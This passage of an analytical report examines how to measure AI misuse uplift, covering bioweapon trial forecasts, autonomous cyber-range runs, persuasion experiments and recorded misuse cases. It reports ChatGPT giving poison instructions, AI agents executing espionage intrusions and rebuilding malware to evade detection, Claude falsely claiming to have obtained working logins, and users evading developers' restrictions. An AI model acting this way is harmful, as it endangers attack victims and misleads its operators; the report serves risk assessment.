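Setting this equal to 0.7 / 0.3 gives an s of about one third. Forecasters also gave a median risk of 1.3% for a trial in which half the participants succeeded, compared with a risk of 0.3% for one in which 5% did. The same reasoning gives an s of 0.37, close to the first estimate. The forecasters probably didn't reason this way, and some may have taken a high success rate as a sign that models would help trained attackers too.

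The forecasts are opinions about a very rare event, and they varied widely. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or below and another quarter put it at 1% or above, a 200-fold difference. The answers were closer together in the second survey, after people had seen the trial's result and each other's answers, but this agreement isn't evidence that the forecasts are accurate. They are still useful as an attempt to connect a laboratory result with the harm people worry about, which the trial can't do by itself.

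The median forecast was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. These forecasts look low if SecureBio and RAND are right that wrong advice was a large part of the problem.

### Repeating the trial

The trial author writing for METR thinks such trials should run about twice a year rather than before each release. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out during the Active Site study. Companies would keep using quicker written tests for each release, and the regular trials would show how far those tests can be trusted. The author accepts that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a trial finds a problem. It can't do so for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

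The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, which is less than the estimated $2.9 million cost of one well-known set of written biology questions. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so letting participants use an additional model adds little. According to the post, people who can run such a study are scarcer than money, and this one took a team of four more than a year. Trials of expert teams working on new designs would be even harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. The author wants pilots of those trials to begin now.

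The same post warns that nobody yet knows whether laboratory trials overestimate or underestimate what happens outside them. Participants may be slow to learn how to use a model, and other companies may take months to build tools that make it more useful. Because good safeguards also take months to develop, the author advises companies to have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

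## Cyber attacks and persuasion, where the output can be used directly

A user can run attack code or send a persuasive message just as the model wrote it. Weapon instructions, however good, still leave someone to get the materials and do the laboratory work.

Code still needs a vulnerable target and defenders who don't react in time, and a message still needs an attentive reader. But the user needs less skill and can recover from mistakes faster. Someone whose script fails can paste the error message back into the chatbot and try again a minute later, whereas a novice whose cells die may lose weeks.

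### Cost and volume

For these outputs, existing tools and hired labor are often a better baseline than web search. Attackers already have software that automates parts of a break-in, and anyone with money can hire someone to write code or persuade people. A model may therefore greatly reduce a well-funded group's costs without letting it do anything new.

A fall in cost can raise expected harm even if the chance of success stays the same. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time and earns the attacker $2,000 when it does, so that an average attempt earns $100. If a hired hacker charges $500 per attempt, nobody will bother. If a model makes the same attempt for $20 and also succeeds 5% of the time, each attempt makes an average profit of $80. The uplift ratio for success is 1 and the difference is 0, yet the number of attempts could go from none to thousands. A better measure for this kind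 of harm is:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

In the example, it falls from $10,000 to $400.

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) graded the evidence that AI had affected each stage of an attack, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use. They concluded that most AI-driven attacks on software had appeared only in research, while attacks on people, such as phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), were already happening on a large scale. One would expect this difference if a message needs less extra work than an intrusion, but the grades also depend on what victims and companies disclose.

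### A verdict of "moderate" in February 2025

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, objected to treating a model's success on a hacking test as direct evidence of risk. The two Cisco researchers wanted to know how much a chatbot would help an attacker who asked it ordinary technical questions during an operation. They wrote 100 such questions, based on a standard public catalogue of attackers' methods, and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each one five times.

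The models answered between 90% and 99% of the questions. Claude's answers were correct 55% of the time, GPT-4's 52% and Gemini's 33%. When the researchers sent short statements of the malicious purpose behind each question, the models complied with 64% to 81% of them. They complied with only 8% to 34% of the blunt requests from an older set of tests. A developer who tested only with the blunt requests would have greatly overestimated how often the models refuse to help attackers. But any system administrator might ask many of the 100 questions, so a model that refused them all would be of little use to honest administrators.

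Someone who saw only those results might have called the risk high. Lukošiūtė and Swanda called it moderate, after asking whether attackers would adopt the tool and how much harm they would do with it:

- **Cost and scale.** A chatbot made an attacker somewhat faster, but didn't greatly cut costs or allow attacks on many more targets at once.
- **Skill.** It helped people learn known techniques sooner, but a complete novice still couldn't carry out a whole attack.
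- **Defences.** The researchers saw no reason to think that its help made attacks harder to detect.
- **Novelty.** It sped up existing kinds of attack and created no new ones.

The argument about uplift depends mostly on how much skill the user needs. If a user has to know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer and carry out each step, a chatbot mainly helps people who were already attackers.

This was a reasonable way to judge a published example at the time, but the verdict has less evidence behind it than the compliance and accuracy figures do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommended measuring what attackers can do without AI but didn't measure it themselves, and nobody in their study attempted an attack, with or without a chatbot. None of the 100 questions covered getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. A 50% accuracy rate is also less reassuring for code than for laboratory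 work, because the user can quickly find out which code works.

They named several developments that would worry them more. One was an open-weight model without safety training that scored much higher on their questions. Another was a freely available tool that automated the work of a ransomware attack after the break-in, which would save labour and let attackers hit more targets. They also accepted that a technical change could suddenly make an unlikely form of misuse practical.

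### When the model carries out the steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. The model works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to take sensitive data from a protected database, and progress is measured against nine milestones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

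AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, gives figures for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December, AISI published results for a much harder range called Zero Energy, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes in detail.

| Range | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
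| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The results on Zero Energy are much more certain, because 12 successes in 12 attempts mean the true success rate in that setup is probably at least 78%.

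Long attacks became feasible partly because an agent can correct itself. Suppose a model writes a 32-step plan in one go, and each step has an independent 80% chance of being right. The whole plan would work less than one time in a thousand. If the model instead carries out the steps and fixes 90% of its errors as they appear, each step ends up right 98% of the time, and the whole attack works 52% of the time. An expert who reads the written plan could correctly say that it would fail, but would greatly underestimate what the same model could do as an agent.

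The user's skill also matters less. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial often couldn't tell the models' good answers from bad ones, but an agent's user doesn't have to choose between answers. On Zero Energy, AISI gave the models only an objective. A novice who could run the same unprotected model from the same starting position would presumably get about the same result.

That would be a very large uplift for a novice, who would almost never finish such a range alone. An expert who could finish it anyway would mainly gain time. These are inferences, because AISI compared models with one another and did not measure how much they helped a human attacker. To measure that, researchers would have to give people of different skill levels the same range and randomly choose who gets the agent. The control group should have the attack software that people already use, or the researchers would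 credit the model with work that an ordinary program can do.

### What a completed run leaves open

A completed attack run shows whether the model's output works, which a transcript usually doesn't. The result applies only to the network tested and depends heavily on the test conditions.

AISI designed the Zero Energy range to be hard. It spent five months building it and left no deliberate route through it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. But the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the usual Windows protections. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to alarms. It was also small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations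 now rely on.

A setup error also helped the models. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that the models started with more access to internal systems than planned, though without login details. If AISI had published only the success rate, readers would have assumed that the models broke in from outside. Anyone who publishes a run should therefore state the number of attempts, the starting position, the defences, the budget and any human help.

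Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

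An earlier assessment of GPT-6 Astra seems to conflict with AISI's. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, concludes that attackers could use the model to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Yet the same model solved Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened, every time. The two organisations probably mean different things by "hardened", which is another reason to ask exactly which defences were in place.

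Failed runs are weaker evidence than successful ones, because a model that fails may succeed with more computing. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's set of narrower tests. Without the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt. A company that reports that its model failed should also report how much computing it allowed.

### Whether the 2025 verdict still holds

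Lukošiūtė and Swanda's questions are still the right ones, but several of the answers have changed for models that act as agents.

Cost has changed the most. The median successful run on Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $100 an hour, a human expert would cost $2,000 for the 20 hours that AISI allows for The Last Ones, an easier range. Lower cost also makes larger-scale attacks possible, because one person can run many copies of a model at once. Attackers also need much less skill, at least once they have some access to the network. The Astra models devised new techniques during the test, so it is no longer safe to assume that AI only speeds up known ones.

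The judgement about defences has held up better. None of AISI's ranges had defenders who fought back. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although the newer model was better at attacking networks and finding flaws. If most attacks fail because they are detected, real-world risk may have grown much less than the range results suggest. Repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice something.

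Access is the other limit. Attackers can't simply use the versions AISI tested, because the public versions have safeguards, but they can download open-weight models and often remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. A full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far than the others, and its low price per run helps an attacker only if some runs succeed. If 1% did, each success would cost $119 on average.

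Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models may have capabilities comparable to those of the Astra models in 2027. That would be close to the situation Lukošiūtė and Swanda said would worry them.

"Moderate" may still be a fair verdict on a chatbot that answers an attacker's technical questions, though the test would need repeating with current models. It no longer seems right for agents. The gap in dates alone is a reason for caution, because AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would have grown about 25-fold between the paper and the Zero Energy results, and the leading models of spring 2026 were already ahead of the trend. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat cyber-risk assessments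 from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

### Persuasion against skilled people

Persuasive text requires even less of its user than code does, because the user doesn't have to break into a system. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive models are in four pre-registered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

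In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, and rated the proposal again. The researchers assigned the partner at random and didn't tell participants whether it was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

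The human persuaders included ordinary online workers and the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. A fourth group was 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising company. Most of the persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
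|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by only one point, which wasn't statistically significant, and still trailed the AI by about four points.

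The AI's lead over human debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write about as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The restriction also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate. The restriction changed length, speed and content together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims, but it suggests that much of the AI's advantage comes from volume, even within a single conversation.

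In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio compares the increases over the control group, not total donations, and it is quite uncertain because the canvassers' increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, though small in absolute terms.

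When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A separate follow-up to the donation experiment, after about four and a half months, found that neither the AI nor the canvassers had a clear effect on new donations. So one conversation would probably do little to change an election months away, but it could be enough for a scam that needs immediate payment.

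The comparison may also have disadvantaged the humans, who could not paste in prepared text and might do better in speech than in writing. Participants had signed up for paid conversations with strangers, whereas real targets can close the chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

### What a comparison with experts can answer

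A search baseline measures what the same person could do without the model, while a comparison with human experts tests whether a model could replace someone the user might otherwise hire. The two can give very different results, even for the same conversations.

Adding the AI's lead to each group's own effect gives the AI an effect of about 12.9 points, which is about 2.7 times that of the ordinary online workers and 1.6 times that of the debaters. The online workers are the closer comparison for a lone scammer who would otherwise write the messages personally, while debaters or canvassers are the closer comparison for a political campaign that can already hire skilled people.

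A model can give uplift without beating experts. One that was only as persuasive as a debater would still help a scammer who has no debater. It would also help a campaign if it were cheaper than human canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23, and a canvasser can hold only a few of those an hour. A campaign could run thousands of AI conversations at once, if enough people were willing to talk.

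The comparison with experts doesn't measure what a user adds. The AI worked alone, following instructions from researchers who already knew which strategies were effective. To measure uplift for an ordinary user, researchers would need to let people set up the AI themselves and compare them with people who had only search and their own writing.

Policy debates and charity appeals are also only proxies for fraud, and a scammer may not want the most convincing message. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately write emails most people will see through, so that only the easiest victims reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing a model's emails are would measure the wrong skill.

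### How the test changes with the harm

The same evidence can therefore settle a dispute about one kind of output and say little about another:

| Output | What stands between it and harm | Fitting baseline | Evidence that would settle uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a biological or chemical weapon | Materials, practical skill, production and release | The same person with search, books and older models | A randomised laboratory trial on a safe proxy task |
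| Answers to an attacker's technical questions | The attacker's skill, access to a target, defenders | The same person with search and existing attack software | A randomised trial on a simulated network, with several skill levels |
| A cyber attack that the model carries out | Getting a capable model without safeguards, a way in, defenders who respond | Existing attack software or a hired hacker, for the same money | Completed runs against active defenders, cost per success, and a trial with novices |
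| Persuasive conversations | Reaching people and keeping their attention | The user's own writing, or a hired persuader if the user could afford one | A randomised comparison of what people do, with a later follow-up and the cost per person persuaded |
| Scam messages | Delivery, spam filters, collecting the money | The messages scammers already use | The share of consenting test subjects who take the bait, and the cost of each |

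## What recorded misuse shows

All the studies so far were tests whose participants had no wish to hurt anybody. Records of real use, such as chat logs found by a developer or the police, come from people who wanted the answers for their own purposes. They can show what such people ask for, how long they persist, and whether safeguards stop them in the ordinary product. They also give some indication of how many people try, which a trial can't measure.

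But a real case has no control arm. Suppose a washing machine owner's phone contains a long chat about drum bearings, and the machine now runs quietly. The owner may have followed the chat or a video, or a neighbour may have done the repair. Three tests help to separate these possibilities:

1. **Use.** Did the person use the output?
2. **Availability.** Was the same help at hand elsewhere?
3. **Effect.** Did the output change what the person did, or how well it worked?

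Use is generally the easiest to establish. If the chatbot named the wrong bearing and the owner has a receipt for it, they almost certainly acted on the answer. Availability depends on what else this owner had, such as a manual or a friend in the trade. It isn't enough that the information was public, as the trials with novices showed. Effect is the hardest to establish because it means estimating what the owner would have done without the chat. The best evidence is usually a change of plan right after the chat, or a comparison with similar owners who had no chatbot.

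A case can show that people used a model's output without showing how much it helped them. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) recounts a news report that members of the jihadist group Boko Haram asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then rode them in a successful attack. If the report is right, they used the output. Pearl points out that a good book on off-road riding would probably have helped too. The riders also practised a lot, so nobody can tell how much the chatbot's advice contributed.

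### The ChatGPT conversations

Pearl mainly discusses a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026. According to the Journal, hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT since the summer of 2025 how to make poisons and biological weapons, and it had given some of them instructions. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests were about poisons. The company suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and US law did not require it to.

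The most alarming claim is that outside specialists in biology and terrorism reviewed the conversations and judged some of them "deadly accurate". This is better evidence than an unreviewed screenshot, but the Journal got the verdict from "people familiar with the matter", not from the reviewers, and it is unclear how many conversations it covers. Retellings also differ on who judged that someone with high-school biology could follow the answers. Herald Business attributes this judgement to the outside experts, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* and Antena 3's *Chatboții AI știu să creeze arme biologice letale* attribute it to company employees.

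Nothing in these reports shows that anyone used an answer. The closest case is a user who, according to Antena 3, received detailed instructions for making ricin, a poison found in castor beans, and then spoke of planning to kill their parents. OpenAI suspended that account as well without alerting the authorities, and the reports don't cover what the user did next. Some of the hundreds of users may only have been curious. The Journal could not tell whether similar conversations with Claude, Gemini and Grok were real attempts or tests of the chatbots' limits, according to Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*. The Decoder says it is still unclear whether chatbots create new risks or only make existing information easier to find.

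OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. It also said it refers users to law enforcement when it finds a credible, real-world danger. That claim is hard to reconcile with the ricin case, unless OpenAI had some reason to disbelieve the user. A spokesperson added that the company's safeguards had since become "significantly stronger".

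Nobody disputes in these replies that ChatGPT answered, so the conversations are strong evidence that safeguards failed with ordinary users, and fairly good second-hand evidence that some answers were correct. They are also evidence of demand, which transcripts made by testers can't provide, but they provide almost no evidence about uplift.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is more first-hand because it describes what the company's own investigators found. It includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic says it knows of no private company that had previously published this kind of evidence about its own platform.

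| Subject of the research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Edited research documents, and wrote code for the platform that served the researchers | Blocked the original grant application |
| Bird flu in mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing for several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
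| Animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them | Let most of it through |
| Redesigned toxins | Helped with computational design and progress reports | Let most of it through |

Anthropic's five findings concern covert access and dual-use research, rather than attempts to make a weapon. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It found that they or their suppliers had evaded its regional restrictions, and that some had hidden what they were working on. It suspects that some of the research could support a weapons programme, partly because of the institutions involved. But the venom project had an explicit medical goal, and the bird flu work could help doctors recognise a dangerous natural strain early.

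In several of the cases the scientists clearly used Claude's work, though Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone submitted the orthopoxvirus application. These were working scientists with access to other models, and some had specialised laboratories, which suggests that the uplift was low. The platform behind the chikungunya work learned to send more permissive competitors the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic concludes from the bird flu case that its safeguards limited the help by pushing the researcher towards weaker models. The chikungunya case suggests that strict safeguards at one company may instead send some users to another.

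Anthropic explicitly estimates the effect in the bird flu case, calling the uplift limited and mainly clerical. It based this judgement on the conversations and its knowledge of the two models, and nobody could compare the researcher's progress with and without them. The hour spent on the orthopoxvirus application shows a large time saving on paperwork, but a faster application speeds up the laboratory work only if writing it was holding the project back.

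Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers persistently get around its controls, not that Claude is now bringing biological attacks closer. When it reviewed 30 days of activity from institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also uses the cases to argue for checking who its biology users are and keeping enough data to spot misuse. Those measures may well be right, but outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic withheld the institutions, the countries and many of the scientific details. It had a good reason, since naming scientists it doesn't accuse of anything could expose them to harm.

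### The Gujarat arrest

In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old physician and accused him of preparing ricin for the Islamic State group. The New York Times dates the arrest to August, but the Indian reports all date it to November. India's National Investigation Agency took over the case in January 2026 and later charged him and two other men. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*, the agency says he turned his home into a secret laboratory under a foreign handler's guidance.

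No court had tested these allegations when IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* reported the charges. The accused man's lawyer told The Indian Express (*From invisible life to national probe*) that a stranger had lured him into what he thought was a castor oil business, that nobody had instructed him to extract ricin, and that police found no ricin on him. If that is true, his questions to a chatbot may not have been misuse.

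A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an assessment by Indago Technologies that he used a chatbot and ordinary search engines to look up chemicals and possible suppliers. Even if the police are right, neither account shows which answers he acted on.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that, based on public reports, the doctor had sought information already available online. Google said it didn't have enough information to comment. OpenAI's reply would be stronger if it were based on the doctor's chatbot conversations, but other evidence supports it. Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat ATS foils Hyderabad doctor’s bio-terror plot disguised as business trip* reports that, according to police, the men's phones held detailed instructions from abroad for preparing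 the poison. ThePrint adds that poisons such as ricin are common in the literature of the Islamic State branch allegedly behind the plot. A trained doctor with a handler and written instructions probably needed a chatbot less than most people would.

There is also no sign that the chatbot made the plot work better. According to Alexe, investigators concluded that the doctor had not yet isolated any ricin. Alexe also cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, most of them before chatbots existed and none with mass casualties. This plot seems to have got about as far as many earlier ones, though the chatbot may have helped him get there faster or find a supplier he would otherwise have missed. The public evidence in the Gujarat case shows that an alleged plotter consulted a chatbot, but it shows very little about uplift.

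### Espionage by AI agents

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic said Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work.

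Security researchers outside Anthropic complained that the company had published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let others check whether the events happened as it described. Some also argued that the attackers had relied on well-known tools and done nothing new. This second objection concerns availability, and it could be correct even if every detail of Anthropic's report is true. The model could still have had an effect, because a group that needs a tenth of the labour can attack more targets with the same tools.

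Anthropic's September 2026 report says that this way of working has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. It also lists technical traces for some operations, which partly answers the earlier complaint. The report defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have caused without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. This definition is sensible, but a developer sees only what happened with AI and has to estimate what would have happened without it.

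Recorded misuse can show that an actor used AI output without showing how much it helped. Anthropic, for example, describes a Russian-speaking actor who targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The actor's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malicious software, and rebuilt the software until they no longer did. The actor almost certainly used the output. But Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reports linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group that was breaking into governments before such agents existed. The agents therefore probably saved the actor time and labour rather than giving it a new ability. In July 2026, Microsoft described the same method of attacking hotel Wi-Fi guests, which supports the account of the attack but not the estimate of how much AI contributed.

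The evidence of speed is stronger for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group. After breaching one software provider, they took about 34 hours to steal more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. The group was already known for large thefts, so investigators could estimate AI's effect by comparing these 34 hours with the time and staff its earlier thefts required.

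### What the record leaves out

Developers choose what to disclose. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel it found, not typical ones, so their average severity can't show how severe misuse is in general. The ChatGPT conversations became public because people talked to a newspaper. A company that publishes nothing may have had no serious cases, or it may have chosen not to disclose them. Comparing companies by the number of cases they publish would therefore penalise the more open ones.

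Suspending an account protects the public, but afterwards the developer usually can't see whether the person gave up, bought a book or moved to another model. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic learned what happened next only because the operator returned within days of the ban and Anthropic detected them again.

Often no single company sees the whole project. The chikungunya platform used several companies' models and a service that didn't retain the content of conversations. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with any developer. Failed plots also leave little trace, because someone who tries and fails to make a poison has no reason to tell anyone.

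Filters that look for openly stated malicious intent will also catch careless people more often than careful ones, because, as Anthropic observes, such statements are often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. Ordinary questions can go unnoticed. Fortune (2026) describes a South Korean suspect whom police accuse of killing two men with sedatives and alcohol. OpenAI told the magazine that the suspect's questions to ChatGPT were factual and would not have raised alarms.

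Even large collections of cases include only detected misuse. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of these accounts had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. That may mean attackers mostly want help with malware, or that malware is easier to detect than a question about how a company's network is organised. Trends are just as ambiguous. If a developer catches 10% of misuse one year and 20% the next, its case count will double even if misuse stays the same.

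### Rare catastrophes and common crimes

When attacks are very rare, the lack of an increase is weak evidence that chatbots give no real help with weapons of mass destruction, although companies and sceptics sometimes argue that real help would have led to more attacks by now. Suppose models have tripled the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people, from 1% to 3%, adding 200 expected deaths a year. Even with that increase, there would be a 91% chance of three years without an attack, compared with 97% if models had made no difference. After three such years, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should lower the probability that models tripled the risk only from 50% to 48%.

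Counting plots as well as attacks makes a change in the rate only slightly easier to detect. The ricin plots and incidents that Alexe cites average a little under one a year. Even if the rate stayed at one a year, about a quarter of years would have two or more by chance, so it could take many years to notice that the rate had doubled.

Common crime is different because there are enough cases to count. If a bank normally records 1,000 frauds of some kind each month, an increase of 100 is about three times the usual random variation. Chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the bank would still have to rule out other causes, such as a new payment app. If the number stayed flat while criminals used chatbots heavily, that would be evidence that chatbots don't have a large effect on successful fraud.

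Individual cases of common crime also tend to show more about scale. In April 2026, Anthropic found a China-based studio running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the supposed people. In two weeks, over 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 users. A person typing one message a minute for eight hours a day would write 6,720 in that time, so the studio would have needed about 350 people to match the volume. It employed some people, mainly for tasks the model couldn't do, such as live video calls. The studio clearly used the output, and it could realistically have hired people to write the messages instead, though this would have been much more expensive. The extent of the harm is unknown, because the number of messages doesn't show how much money the users lost.

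### What a useful disclosure would contain

A developer that wants its cases to inform judgements of uplift should report four things about each:

- **The user's apparent skill**, and the evidence for it. A user who corrects the model's terminology is probably trained, whatever they claim to be.
- **What the user obtained.** This includes the requests that the model refused and the number of attempts.
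- **What was already available**, both publicly and to this user. A paired search test would answer the public part better than a company's assurance.
- **What happened next.** The user may have bought materials, changed a plan, moved to another model or stopped. If the developer doesn't know, it should say so.

The developer should also disclose how many cases it found and how it chose the ones it published. As with redacted transcripts, an independent body could hold the dangerous details, along with users' identities, and check the answers for errors.

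A proposed US law might supply some of this information. DonanımHaber's *ChatGPT, yüzlerce kullanıcıya biyolojik silah tarifi verdi* describes a bill, introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026, that would require developers to report safety incidents involving biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats to the Commerce Department within seven days. Developers could describe a conversation in that time but usually couldn't learn its outcome, so a second report some months later would add a lot. For the user who asked about ricin and then spoke of killing their parents, the second report could include whether anyone had checked on the parents, whether the user had bought anything, and whether the instructions would have worked.

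## Reaching a verdict, with the 2026 bioweapon transcripts as the example

Even if a model gives uplift, how much people should worry about it also depends on how many people would attempt the harm and how much damage each success would do.

### From uplift to risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. They estimated the yearly damage from each kind by multiplying four factors, in a fuller version of the formula for expected harm given earlier:

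expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If a model raised each of the four factors by 20%, an uplift trial would show a risk ratio of only 1.2, but expected damage would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

The gains from each factor multiply together, so Murray and colleagues compare their logarithms, which add, to find which factor contributes most. If a model doubles the number of attackers and triples their chance of success, expected damage rises sixfold. The extra attackers account for log 2 / log 6 of the rise, or 39%, and the higher success rate for the other 61%.

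A small rise in the success rate can matter more than a large one if each success does far more damage. The figures in this comparison are invented:

| | Online scam | Attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 10 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 100 | 1 |
| Chance of success without and with the model | 1% and 3% | 1% and 1.2% |
| Damage per success | $2,000 | $1 billion |
| Expected damage added per year | $4 million | $20 million |

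The model triples the scammers' success rate and raises the saboteurs' rate by only a fifth, but its help to the saboteurs adds five times as much expected damage. The increase in the saboteurs' rate would also be much harder to detect. By the formula given earlier, a trial with 80% power needs about 770 people per arm to detect a rise from 1% to 3%, and about 43,000 to detect a rise from 1% to 1.2%. For the most damaging harms, no affordable trial can rule out every increase that would matter.

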